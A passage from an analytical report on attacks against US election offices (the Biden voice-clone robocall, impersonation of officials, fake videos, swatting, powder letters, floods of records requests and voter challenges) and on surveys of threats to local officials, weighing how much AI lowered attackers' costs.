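| Surge in website traffic | State government sites, October 2022 | Drop box locator, November 2026; may not have been an attack | Not shown |

Every later case has a close precedent, so none is a new kind of attack. AI could have made any of them cheaper, but the public accounts don't show that it did. This is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024, because Britain's NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in general in autumn 2026, and American election offices had fewer ways to report one.

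It is also too early to conclude from the quiet election day that no attacks took place, because they can take months to become public. The public learned about the emails to 122 officials from a leaked document in June 2017, seven months after the 2016 election. The FBI didn't issue its warning about the October 2021 invoices until March 2022. If a similar campaign reached election offices in October 2026, the public might not hear of it until the spring or summer of 2027.

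## Recorded cases of impersonation, fake video and hoax emergencies

Robocalls, fake videos and bomb threats leave a fuller public record than phishing, because they have to get attention to work, while phishing works best when nobody notices it. For a few of these attacks, investigators have published how the attacker worked and what it cost. The table lists the main cases, some of which used AI.

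| Case | AI use | Known cost | Recorded effect on election offices | Possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | Cloned voice | $150 for the recording | None; aimed at voters | Yes, with a human mimic |
| Messages posing as senior officials, 2023–2025 | Cloned voices in some messages | Unknown | None | Yes, by text message |
| Fake ballot video, Pennsylvania, October 2024 | None; staged | Unknown | County had to publish a rebuttal | Yes |
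| Fake ballot seizure, Houston, November 2026 | None; reused photos | Almost nothing | None | Yes |
| Swatting of secretaries of state, 2024 | Not mentioned | A phone call | False emergency reports about officials | Yes |
| Bomb threats, November 2024 | Not mentioned | An email | Threats to polling places in five states | Yes |
| Powder letters, 2024–2026 | Not mentioned | Stamps, envelopes, flour or yeast | Evacuations in at least two states | Yes |

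### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call from someone who sounded like President Biden. The caller used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey", and urged them to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls.

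The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, reconstructed the operation from emails, text messages and payment records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to a street magician he knew at 8:57 on Saturday morning. The magician used voice software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions of the recording 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through a payment app. On Sunday evening a robocall company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

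The recording therefore cost 1.6 cents per call. Kramer paid the magician $150, which he said was meant to be a fair fee, so someone who knew how to use the software could probably have made the recording for less. Starks (2024) observed in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that Kramer needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150 to make the recording. To reach voters, he also needed a list of likely Democratic voters and a company willing to call them.

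A good human mimic could have read the same script. If the mimic had charged $500 and each call had cost three cents to place (both figures are invented), the campaign would have cost $437 with AI and $787 without it, a saving of 44%. With ten times as many calls, AI would have saved only 10%, because everyone hears the same recording and the attacker pays for it once. In tailored phishing, however, AI saves a larger share in bigger campaigns because it makes each email cheaper.

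AI may have mattered more for speed than for cost. Kramer asked for the recording only two or three days before the calls, and a human impersonator might not have been available that weekend.

Kramer also disguised where the calls came from. People are more likely to answer a local number, so he looked through campaign finance filings and chose the number of a former state Democratic Party chair. Under a system meant to make this harder, the phone company that puts a call on the network grades how sure it is that the caller has a right to the number shown. Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls on the network. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) accused it of wrongly giving calls the top grade, which made other companies less likely to block them or flag them as suspicious. Faking the number did not need AI, and someone posing as a secretary of state's office could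 do the same.

Many of the confused voters called the former party chair, eleven of them by about eight that evening. The chair spent the rest of the night and all of Monday trying to correct the false message. The FCC's account describes no effect on the town and city clerks who ran the primary, but clerks can still lose time to calls aimed at voters. Amy Cohen, who heads the national association of state election directors, said in an article published by ThePrint that even without AI, "every election official spends hours chasing their tails because of robocalls".

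No one knows how many people stayed home because of the calls, so the cost per lost vote is unknown. If the calls had kept one voter in 100 at home, the recording would have cost about $1.57 per lost vote, plus the cost of the calls.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, 40,000 times what the recording cost. It had verified 3,000 of the calls and charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the offence was serious. Lingo settled its own case for $1 million. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024).

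A jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted creating the calls but testified that they were a warning about AI and "my one good deed this year", as CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reported. He had given Ramer (2024) of the Associated Press the same explanation soon after the magician went public. The League of Women Voters and several voters also brought a civil suit against Kramer and three companies. The companies settled, and the court then issued an order against Kramer, according to the League.

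Fines this large might deter an American consultant but would do little to deter a foreign government. They also deter only people who expect to get caught, and Kramer had told the magician that the faked number made the calls untraceable. Investigators traced the calls back through the phone companies and sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter 16 days after the calls.

The robocall used AI to speed up an existing kind of attack. In 2020, voters in several states had received recorded calls falsely warning that voting by mail would give their details to the police and debt collectors. Kramer could also have made his call without AI, since a consultant with decades of campaign experience could have found and paid a mimic.

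### Cloned voices of senior officials

Attackers have also used cloned voices to try to take over officials' accounts. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April someone had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former senior federal or state officials. The sender was trying to get into their personal accounts, which an attacker could then use to approach their colleagues.

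In December the FBI published a second notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), which dated this activity back to at least 2023 and included senior state officials among the people impersonated. The earlier start date suggests that such messages can circulate for a long time before the authorities recognise a pattern, so the absence of a warning about election offices in 2026 is only weak evidence that no office received such messages.

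According to the notice, the attacker usually begins by texting the victim about a subject the victim knows well, then almost immediately asks to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal. There the attacker may ask for an authentication code, copies of documents, money or an introduction to someone else. The code lets the attacker copy the victim's contact list.

The FBI didn't say how many messages were sent, what they cost or how many people complied, so we can't tell from its notices how much voice cloning helped. Most attackers first contacted their victims by text, which needs no cloned voice. The campaign that broke into thousands of messaging accounts in 2026 obtained similar codes by posing as Signal's support service. Cloning would help most when a victim becomes suspicious and wants to hear the person speak.

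Someone used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to leave voicemails for foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to Fortune's *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI* (2025). Voicemail suits an impostor because the recipient can't ask questions during the message.

Neither FBI notice mentions election officials. But an attacker posing as a secretary of state would have a plausible reason to contact every county clerk in the state. A clerk would be even less likely to doubt a message from the secretary's real account, and an attacker who had taken over that account would have little need to clone the secretary's voice.

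### Deepfakes of election officials

No publicly confirmed attack from 2024 to November 2026 appears to have used a deepfake of a local election official or a cloned voice on a call to an election office. Some of the best-known examples come from training exercises and can easily be mistaken for real incidents.

Arizona's exercise in December 2023 included participants from 14 of the state's 15 counties. Besides the fake recording about polling hours, they received AI-written emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office, according to the Brennan Center. They also saw AI-generated photos of an election official apparently committing a crime. The organisers made deepfake videos from material on the secretary of state's social media account. No attacker had used any of this material against an Arizona office.

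Arizona held more exercises in 2024. *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway* (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024) describes a fictional news headline about shootings at polling places and officials moving the election to 6 November. Some scenarios used deepfake video and cloned voices to confuse poll workers. The exercises show that officials took the threat seriously and that organisers could make the material, but not how often attackers attempt such attacks.

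The only election example in the voice-cloning section of EI-ISAC's October 2024 paper is the Biden robocall. The paper's examples of people posing as election staff are less technical. In one county, two women with ID cards visited a registered voter, said they worked for another county's election office and left a complaint form. A visit like this takes far longer than a phone call, so with AI, impersonating an election office could take much less time, provided that a call would work just as well.

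The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence that fake public videos are rare than that fake private calls are. A deepfake of a county clerk destroying ballots has to reach many people to do damage, so the clerk, reporters and fact-checkers would probably hear about it. A call in a supervisor's cloned voice may reach only one clerk and leave no recording. If it works, that clerk may never realise the voice was fake, since people are poor at recognising cloned voices.

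Fact-checkers have found AI-made videos of polling places. In September 2026, one seemed to show masked police officers walking around a polling station and watching people vote. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no credible evidence that this had happened. The video could have frightened voters and led them to call their local election office, but it did not impersonate an election official.

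### Staged videos and borrowed photos

A widely watched fake video from the 2024 election was staged with props and involved no AI. Released in late October, it seemed to show someone opening mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, cursing Donald Trump and tearing up the ballots marked for him. US officials said Russia had made and spread the video to create doubt about the election (Texas Public Radio, 2024).

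The envelopes and ballots in the video did not match the ones Bucks County uses. The county published a correction three hours after the video appeared. Users on X shared the correction fewer than 100 times, while people had viewed the video hundreds of thousands of times. These figures exaggerate the difference, because one share can lead to many views, but the correction probably still reached far fewer people than the video.

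The county had to respond during one of the busiest periods of its year. Its staff would still have had to look for errors, write a statement and answer questions if AI had made the video. AI could have saved the makers from printing props and filming, but it might not have got the envelopes right, and they would still have needed to know what a Bucks County ballot looks like.

About a week later, another video showed a man who claimed to be from Haiti and to have voted several times in Georgia. US intelligence agencies attributed that one to Russia as well. Staging such a scene takes a performer, a phone and a script, which a government can easily afford. AI would be more useful to someone who works alone and doesn't want to appear on camera.

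Russian operations may still prefer to use real people. In October 2026, videos believed to be linked to Russia used real people's names and photographs to spread false stories about two Democratic Senate candidates, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Because the videos targeted candidates, they do not show that attackers had turned to election offices.

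Other hoaxes take even less work than a staged video. On election day in 2026, a social media post claimed that the FBI had raided a site in Houston and seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots, all marked for Democrats. Users reposted it almost 10,000 times. The FBI said there had been no such raid, according to 央广网's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a Chinese state media report. The pictures showed ballots from San Francisco and a vehicle from the FBI's Atlanta office.

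The Houston account called itself a comedy account and often posted satire, so the post may have been meant as a joke. Finding three photos online takes almost no time or money. An image generator could have produced a ballot labelled with the right county, removing one clue that the post was false. But thousands of people shared the post even with the wrong ballots.

Rumours can also start from a mistake. The day after the election, a post claimed that a man who had died 16 years earlier was still registered to vote in Harris County, Texas. The post cited a real text message reminding someone of that name to vote. Fact-checkers found a living voter with the same name in the county's records, and the reminder had gone to the wrong phone. In 2024, voters across one state received texts with the wrong polling place, which EI-ISAC attributed to an error. Election offices have to correct such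 false information even though nobody intended an attack.

### Swatting and bomb threats

Swatting is older than generative AI, and several election officials have been targets. EI-ISAC's paper records the swatting of a secretary of state in January 2024 and reports of similar incidents against election officials in other states. Another secretary of state reported two swattings within 48 hours in August 2024. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, was swatted in December 2023.

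The paper does not say that any of these callers used AI, but in 2023 sellers on the messaging app Telegram were offering swatting calls in computer-generated voices. These voices hide the caller's identity and do not need to imitate anyone, because the dispatcher does not know the caller. Older text-to-speech software could already read a script aloud. Modern systems can also answer the dispatcher's questions, which may make the report more believable. They could also let one person run many calls at once.

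AI saves an attacker almost no time or money on a single swatting call, because someone who already has a phone and is willing to commit the crime can make the call in a few minutes. Paying for a synthetic voice could even make the call more expensive, though it might lower the risk of arrest. AI could save much more for an attacker who wanted to swat hundreds of clerks on the same morning, but no such attack on election officials is on record.

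A swatter also needs the official's address. CISA expected AI to speed up the search for personal details, but attackers had other ways to get them. In 2022 a misconfigured system exposed personal data on election officials and poll workers in several states, and EI-ISAC confirmed the stolen data was genuine. In July 2024 someone filmed election workers, posted the video on YouTube and published personal information about some of them. Local officials said staff then received dozens of calls and emails.

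Hoax bomb threats, which require no conversation with the target, affected polling places in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin on election day in 2024. The FBI said that many appeared to come from Russian email domains, according to the political commentator Crawford (2026) in *The Election Threats Trump Won't Talk About*. This is only weak evidence that the senders were Russian, since people in other countries can open accounts on those domains too.

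Emailing a hoax threat costs an attacker almost nothing, because one email can go to any number of addresses. In January 2024, hoax threats to state capitols, courthouses and other government buildings caused disruption in at least 12 states, according to EI-ISAC. AI-written text could hardly have made the threats cheaper, but varied wording might have made them harder to dismiss, as with records requests. Police who see the same email in several counties can treat it as a single hoax.

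A single bomb threat at an Ohio polling place on election day in 2026 briefly forced voters to cast their ballots outdoors, DiMolfetta reported. How much such a threat disrupts the election office's work depends mainly on how long police need to search the building, which the sender's software does not affect.

### Powder letters

Letters containing powder are the clearest example of an attack whose cost AI does little to lower. In November 2023, election officials in several states received suspicious letters, some laced with fentanyl. One read "End elections now." More powder arrived in September 2024 in packages from a self-described "United States Traitor Elimination Army". Axios (2024) reported that Colorado and a dozen other states, from Massachusetts to Wyoming, each confirmed a package. Officials evacuated election offices in Kansas and Wyoming, ABC News reported.

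In November 2026 federal prosecutors charged an Oklahoma City man with sending these and later letters. By then, officials in nearly every state had received similar mail, according to *Oklahoma man charged with mailing threats, substances to election officials nationwide* (Johnson, 2026). The first letters contained a three-page "Declaration of War", and some envelopes carried threats in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. Investigators traced a prepaid phone to a Walmart, where records showed purchases of stamps, envelopes and three ingredients that can be used to make invisible ink (turmeric, vinegar and an iodine solution).

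Investigators linked more than 700 mailings in autumn 2026 to the same sender, according to KIRO 7's *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). The powder in the letters tested so far was yeast or flour. Some of the mailings went to members of Congress, pollsters, journalists and federal agents, so election officials did not receive all of them.

Suppose postage and materials cost $1 per letter, or $700 for 700 letters, and the sender spent three hours, worth $60, writing a three-page text for all of them. A free chatbot that did the writing would reduce the total from $760 to $700, or by 8%. The percentage would be smaller if the total included the work of filling and posting the envelopes, which someone would still have to do.

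Another man pleaded guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials, including Ohio's secretary of state, between July 2024 and May 2025. According to the Justice Department, many of the letters contained white powder, and the return addresses belonged to officials' staff, law firms and other people in the community. Like a cloned voice, a familiar return address gives the recipient a reason to trust the sender, and copying one onto an envelope costs nothing.

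Low-tech attackers are not necessarily easier to catch than those who use AI. Within ten days of the Biden robocall, investigators traced some of the calls to Lingo. Lingo named the company that passed it the calls, and that company identified the robocall firm whose client was Kramer. The arrest in the Oklahoma case came more than two years after the first letters.

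## Records requests and voter challenges

The law requires election offices to answer public records requests and protects the people who send them, so offices can't delete these requests as they can phishing emails. Requests already cost almost nothing to send before AI, so any effect of AI is more likely to show in how many arrive and how much work each one causes.

### How one request can take 135 hours

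On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, four activists in Dobson, North Carolina, began photographing printouts from the voting machines that Surry County had used two years earlier. The county's election director, Michella Huff, and her staff had spent 135 hours preparing the papers while also getting ready for the midterms, according to PBS's *Public records requests create challenges for North Carolina’s election system, workers* (2024). That is more than three weeks of full-time work for one person. The office had also spent over $600 on storage because it had to keep the printouts months longer than state law required.

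To answer a records request, staff have to work out what the requester wants, find it, check what the law allows them to release, remove private details and copy the rest. *Trump supporters have flooded local election offices with requests* (2022), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes this work in another North Carolina county, Brunswick. One employee took days to copy the paper record of a recount, and a colleague who was also responsible for the polling places spent a whole day in a warehouse looking for ballot envelopes. Yoder and Tan of the Center for Election Innovation & Research, a nonprofit that works with election officials, describe a request in Maricopa County, Arizona, for which nearly half the office's staff spent four days sorting and scanning 20,000 documents.

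Thirty-eight states set deadlines for answering records requests, and 27 of those allow no extension, according to Green's law review article *FOIA-Flooded Elections*. In eight states, the deadline is three days or less. A large office can give the work to a records clerk, but Grace Bannasch, the town clerk of Shutesbury, Massachusetts, told The Daily Beast that she was the only employee in her elections office (*Stop the Steal Fans Are Burying Election Workers in Record Requests*).

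### Is a flood of requests an attack?

Matt Crane, who heads the Colorado County Clerks Association, called the 2022 requests "a denial-of-service attack on local government". Too many requests at once can overwhelm an election office, as they can a website, even if each one is reasonable on its own. But unlike fake web traffic, which is sent only to use up capacity, a records request usually comes from a person who wants the record.

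Most requests are legitimate, and journalists and researchers depend on them. Votebeat's *Records requests are good, but the torrent flowing into election offices* describes a year-long investigation of the problem that required sending records requests to every county in Arizona. Green divides the people behind the surge in requests into national figures who spread claims of fraud, committed state activists, occasional followers who send a letter when asked, and people acting in bad faith. She thinks many of the activists and followers sincerely believe they are protecting elections. Brunswick County's election director said none of the requesters there had been hostile.

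Officials usually can't sort requests by motive, because the law generally treats a requester's purpose as irrelevant. Otherwise, an office could withhold embarrassing records by calling the requester a nuisance. Jim Womack's group, the North Carolina Election Integrity Team, has worked to file requests in 80 of the state's 100 counties. He told PBS that the group's aim was accountability rather than harassment, and that state law clearly entitles residents to examine the records.

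Bad faith is clearer in some cases. After Celia Nabor resigned as an election official in Maricopa County, requesters demanded all her texts and emails, and people online posted her home address with threats. Green counts requests that fit such a pattern as bad faith, though the text of these requests alone would not have shown it.

### The 2022 campaign

In mid-August 2022 Mike Lindell, chief executive of MyPillow and an ally of Donald Trump, told supporters at a meeting in Missouri to request "cast vote records" from every election office in the country. A cast vote record shows how one unnamed voter voted across the whole ballot, and some voting machines can export these records as a large spreadsheet. Within weeks, officials in nearly two dozen states and scores of counties reported a wave of requests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On one Friday in September, hundreds of requests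 arrived at state and county offices in North Carolina.

Many senders had copied a template. Green mentions letters that still contained the words "insert county here". The county clerk in Jackson County, Oregon, told County News that almost all the requests there used copied text or nearly the same wording. Some came with an instruction sheet called "CVRs for Dummies". When clerks in Kentucky asked what certain technical terms meant, some requesters couldn't explain them.

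A template therefore already did much of what a chatbot does now. It let someone who knew nothing about voting machines send a technical request within minutes, for free.

The evidence on the organisers' intent is mixed. Crane argued that Lindell could have requested the records himself, and must have known that a public appeal would overwhelm small offices. Lindell denied wanting to disrupt anything, and said he was trying to get the records before early September, when the 22-month federal retention requirement would expire. The instruction sheet also told readers not to ask for records that activists had already collected from their county. Hundreds of people seem to have ignored that instruction, but it is some evidence that the organisers did not want to flood offices with duplicate requests.

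Office logs show how much requests had grown by then. The table uses figures from PBS, Green and the Inquirer.

| Office | Earlier requests | Requests in 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State Board of Elections | 50–100 a year before 2020 (estimate) | 330 | 3 to 7 times |
| Wisconsin Elections Commission | About 4 a month in 2020 | 17 a month, to September | 4 times |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 100 in 2019 | Nearly 1,200 | 12 times |
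| Fulton County, Georgia | Nearly 200 in 2020 | 326 | 1.6 times |
| Wake County, North Carolina | 50–60 in 2020 | 171 | 3 times |

These counts are rough. Yoder and Tan report a sevenfold increase in Wake County from 2020 to 2022, more than twice what the table shows. Votebeat found that counties often have no system for tracking requests, which may explain such differences. The increases also depend on the starting year. Fulton County's probably looks small because requests had already risen there in 2020.

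Hours are a better measure of the burden than the number of requests, because one letter might ask for a single page and another for 34 types of document. Michigan's Bureau of Elections had spent 600 hours on requests by early September 2022, equal to 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. The bureau estimated that this was about three times as much as in the past. But it is a state office with its own staff, and the hours don't include the work of Michigan's county, city and township clerks.

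All of this happened before ChatGPT came out, which means that much of the large increase in requests from 2019 to 2024 or 2026 can't be due to generative AI. North Carolina's state board received 330 requests in 2022 and 179 in part of 2023, according to Just Security's *America’s Election Officials Fight Disinformation and Death Threats Ahead of 2024*. There was no obvious jump in the first months when people could have used a chatbot, though the board would usually expect few requests in a year between elections.

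### What officials said in 2024

Kimball's *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials* reports results from the Elections & Voting Information Center's 2024 survey of local officials. Sixty-two percent agreed that "unduly burdensome" requests significantly impeded their work, 64% said requests took longer to process than four years earlier, and 72% said a few requests took up a disproportionate amount of time.

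About 13% of officials said that none of their requests were unduly burdensome, and 37.5% said that half or more were. The most common estimates were around 10% of requests. Officials decided for themselves what counted as unduly burdensome, so their answers partly reflect how they felt about the people making the requests.

The survey can't isolate the effect of AI, because the four years it covers include both Lindell's campaign and the arrival of chatbots. Requests may also have taken longer because people asked for more records, or because offices had become more careful about what they released. The answers suggest that a modest rise in the number of requests could matter less than a few more very large ones. An AI model can easily turn a vague suspicion into a list of 34 document types, but people were already writing such lists in 2022.

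### Looking for an AI effect

Yoder and Tan wrote in 2024 that some experts feared generative AI would make the flood of requests worse. They cited an April 2024 WIRED article by Vittoria Elliott whose headline ended "AI Chatbots Could Make It Worse". Chatbots can write these requests because they are short formal letters, but it is much harder to establish whether election offices have received more of them as a result.

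The strongest evidence of AI use comes from the federal Department of Education, which does not run elections. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI wrote some or all of at least 29% of the records requests sent to the department in July 2026, compared with almost none before 2025 (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests*, 2026). Many requesters now use AI, but some of them would have written anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that AI caused 29% of the requests.

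Federal totals also rose well before then. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record 1.7 million federal requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier. The total had already reached 1.5 million in 2024, according to CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). About four fifths of the increase therefore came before 2025, when AI-written requests were still rare at the Department of Education. CJR attributes part of the growth to automated requests funded by right-wing money, and a simple script can send those without generative AI.

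Albuquerque received more than 16,000 records requests in a year, up 300% since 2017, and the city's report said AI tools were the likely cause, according to Albuquerque Journal's *Public records in the age of artificial intelligence*. The city clerk, Ethan Watson, suspects that people use AI to turn details from news articles into requests. Many apparently unconnected people sent hundreds of requests in almost the same words, often at set times. That pattern is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of generative AI, which could easily have varied the wording.

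Albuquerque is a poor guide to election offices because people request its records for different reasons. About 71% of requesters in the first quarter of 2026 wanted police records, often body-camera video that later appeared on YouTube, where it can earn money. Ballot spreadsheets won't attract many viewers, so election offices are unlikely to get requests for that reason. Albuquerque does show that an office can lose most of its time to people who aren't trying to disrupt it, since requests from outside New Mexico made up 47% of the total and took 59% of staff time.

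Records requests to Chautauqua County, New York, had doubled to more than 600 by June 2026, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). The county attorney, Emily Woodard, speculated that people were using ChatGPT to "pump them out very quickly". One attorney was spending three to four days a week on requests, at roughly an hour each, and the county sought $105,982 for another paralegal. Woodard's explanation is plausible, but nothing in the article shows that anyone checked the requests for signs of AI, and the total covers the whole county government, not just election offices.

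AI can also increase requests by making the records more valuable. Newsroom America describes companies that collect records from thousands of agencies and use AI to find sales leads in them. Two of these companies each send about 180,000 requests a year. One of them used to write to Kyle Rowe, the town clerk of Panton, Vermont (population 660), about once a year. It now writes every quarter, and other companies write monthly or more often. These requests are about town spending, but they take up an election official's time because Vermont's town clerks also run elections.

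No election office appears to have published figures for 2025 or 2026 that separate AI-written requests from others. Cuillier's *A Request Too Far* charts request logs from six state and county election offices, but only up to 2024. A New Mexico open-government group warned of "weaponized" requests during the 2026 midterms. Its director said that cities and counties on the East Coast had already received such requests during the last presidential election, but she named none of them in the Albuquerque Journal's account.

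This gap would be fairly easy to fill. Attackers' phishing emails and phone calls often disappear, but an office keeps the requests it receives, and in North Carolina and some other states those requests are public records. Researchers could collect several years of requests from a sample of counties and look for AI-written text, as Cuillier did for the Department of Education. They would have to allow for detection errors, and could use requests from before late 2022 to measure how often their method labels human writing as AI.

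### A requester's minutes and a clerk's hours

An invented example shows where AI could make a difference. Someone wants to send 20 requests to one county office. Each request takes them 2 minutes if they copy and send a template, 45 if they write a new one by hand, and 5 if they get one from a chatbot and check it. As in the earlier example about varied requests, the office needs half an hour for a request it can answer with a ready-made reply and three hours for one that needs its own reply.

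| 20 requests | Requester's time | Clerk's time | Clerk's hours per requester's hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one template | 40 minutes | 10 hours | 15 |
| Different requests, written by hand | 15 hours | 60 hours | 4 |
| Different requests, written with AI | 1 hour 40 minutes | 60 hours | 36 |

AI cuts the time needed to write 20 different requests by 89%. Using it takes the requester an hour longer than copying a template, but gives the clerk six times as much work. That work takes 60 hours, or three weeks for an official in a very small office who spends about 20 hours a week on elections while one is under way.

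The result depends mostly on whether AI-written requests need separate answers. If an AI-written request is for records that don't exist, the clerk may be able to say so in ten minutes, and 20 such requests would take little more than three hours. A single request for real records, written in precise legal language, could take longer than that.

Writing the request was a very small part of the work in Surry County. The four activists spent most of a day with the printouts. If each spent six hours on them and the request took 45 minutes to write, a chatbot could have saved the activists at most 3% of their time, and it would not have changed the staff's 135 hours.

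States have tried several ways to reduce the burden of records requests, and some would work better than others when the wording varies. A 2024 New Jersey law lets officials refuse a request that is identical or substantially similar to one they are already handling. This covers copies of a template, but a requester could use AI to make each letter different enough to get past the rule. Washington State now handles all requests for data from its voter registration database centrally, so their wording makes no difference to county staff. Around an election, Colorado gives county election officials up to 20 working days to respond, instead of three, if the records are not readily available.

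Fees might discourage large batches of requests, whether or not people use AI to write them, and 83% of the officials surveyed supported charging more for excessive work. One said that most requesters "pretty quickly back off" when they get a bill. But a fee also deters a resident with an honest question and little money, while a company or well-funded group can pay it. Fewer officials (48%) supported posting commonly requested records online, which the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) recommends in its *Best Practices* (2025). If cast vote records had been online in 2022, where the law allowed it, clerks could have answered most of Lindell's supporters with a link.

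Offices can also use software to handle requests. Buncombe County, North Carolina, bought a system that combines duplicate requests and speeds up legal review, and the Department of Homeland Security uses AI to help remove private information from documents. If such tools cut the time per request from three hours to one, the 20 varied requests in the example would take 20 hours instead of 60. A county would still need someone to check the documents, because releasing a voter's private details by mistake could do more harm than a late reply.

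### Mass voter challenges

Mass challenges to voters' registrations also often start from public records. An activist gets the voter roll, compares it with another list, such as one of people who have moved, and asks the office to investigate everyone who appears on both. Green cites a September 2022 Associated Press report headlined "Voter Challenges, Records Requests Swamp Election Offices", so this problem also predates ChatGPT.

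EagleAI, a program that activists began promoting in 2023, makes such comparisons easier. It checks voter rolls against other data and flags registrations that a user might challenge. Despite the program's name, this kind of matching doesn't require generative AI. Ordinary database software has long been able to find the same name and address in two lists, and a careful person can do it with a spreadsheet. Challenges prepared with EagleAI are therefore not evidence of what chatbots have done.

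The comparison takes a computer about as long whether it finds ten names or 1,000, but the office may have to look into each one. At ten minutes each, 1,000 names would take 167 hours. Many matches can be wrong because people share names, as the living and dead men in Harris County did. A challenger who doesn't check the matches leaves that work to the office, and some voters may have to prove their right to vote.

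A chatbot could help someone who can't use a spreadsheet write a matching program. That would make it easier for a new attacker, or a sincere volunteer, to get started, but ready-made software such as EagleAI already does the same job. Generative AI could do more if it researched each voter separately, for example by reading obituaries and property records, and wrote an individual reason for every challenge. An office could then no longer reject a whole batch over one obvious matching flaw. No public record shows that anyone has done this to an election office. Someone who filed 1,000 such challenges would also have to defend a separate claim about each voter, and some of those voters would show up to dispute it.

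## Surveys of local election officials

Many threats never appear in incident records. In the corrected edition of the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024), 45% of officials who had received a threat said they had not told the police. Surveys can count those threats and include clerks whose offices keep no log, but the results depend on who answers and what they noticed.

### The two main surveys

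The Brennan Center has surveyed local election officials every year since 2021. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), it emailed 8,760 officials a link to an online questionnaire, and 834 (9.5%) responded. It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, so that those from under-represented kinds of office counted for more.

The Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC) ran seven surveys between 2018 and 2025. It gives jurisdictions with more registered voters a higher chance of selection, and includes every jurisdiction with more than 15,000. According to EVIC, a simple random sample would consist mostly of very small offices, and Michigan and Wisconsin would dominate it because those two states have 3,400 local officials. In 2024 EVIC contacted 3,105 officials online and on paper, and 659 (21.2%) replied. Response rates in earlier years ranged from 28% to 36%.

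Both organisations weight their results to describe the average official, who serves far fewer voters than a big-city official. In EVIC's 2024 tables, 57% of officials serve 5,000 registered voters or fewer. Of those, 19% said someone had threatened them at some point, compared with 67% of officials who serve more than 100,000. The overall figure was 29%, which understates the threats to the offices that serve most voters.

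EVIC has learned that officials in the smallest jurisdictions are reluctant to click on links in emails, a sensible precaution against phishing, so fewer of them answer online-only surveys. The Brennan Center sends its survey invitations by email, so its respondents may include too few of the most careful clerks. Weighting by jurisdiction size can't fix this, because it gives more weight to the small-office clerks who did click.

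In 2024, 14% of officials in the Brennan Center's survey said that someone had threatened them because of their job, compared with 29% in EVIC's. The Brennan Center defined a threat as a statement of intent to cause harm that implies imminent risk to someone's safety, while EVIC asked more broadly about threats made "verbally, in writing, or online". The Brennan Center ran its survey in February and March, and EVIC ran its survey from August to October, just before the presidential election. Because of these differences, a change from one organisation's figure to the other's doesn't show that threats rose or fell over time.

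EVIC's survey has the advantage of recording when the most recent incident happened. About 15% of officials had been threatened within the past year, and another 14% had last been threatened before that. In the largest jurisdictions, 40% had been threatened within the past year. Gronke and colleagues report that more than 75% of officials in those jurisdictions had received personal threats, but EVIC's detailed tables show that this figure is for insults.

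### Reported threats since 2021

The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* counted threats in its 2021 and 2022 editions but did not give a combined figure for threats, harassment and abuse until its 2023 edition.

| Year | Survey dates | Respondents | Received a threat | Threats, harassment or abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | April | 233 | 17% | – |
| 2022 | January–February | 596 | 17% | – |
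| 2023 | March–April | 852 | 11% | 30% |
| 2024, corrected | February–March | 735 | 14% | 36% |
| 2025 | April–May | 858 | – | 38% |
| 2026 | January–February | 834 | 14% | 32% |

The original edition of the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024) gave a combined figure of 38% from 928 respondents. The center later found an error, reweighted the data and lowered the figure to 36%, from 735 respondents. According to its *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), the correction changed the 2024 results by at most four percentage points. The center did not say what the error was or why the number of respondents fell.

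From 2024 to 2026, the center showed respondents the same definitions of harassment, abuse and threats. The 2023 results include no definitions, so the rise from 30% to 36% may partly reflect a change in what respondents counted. All the surveys appear to cover the same time frame. In 2024 the center asked whether officials had "ever" experienced these things because of their job, and its reports for the other years give no time limit either.

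The fall from 38% in 2025 to 32% in 2026 is larger than chance would usually produce. The center gives a margin of error of 3 points for each survey, which corresponds to a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of 3 / 1.96, or 1.53 points. For the difference between two separate surveys, the standard error is

√(1.53² + 1.53²) = 2.16 points

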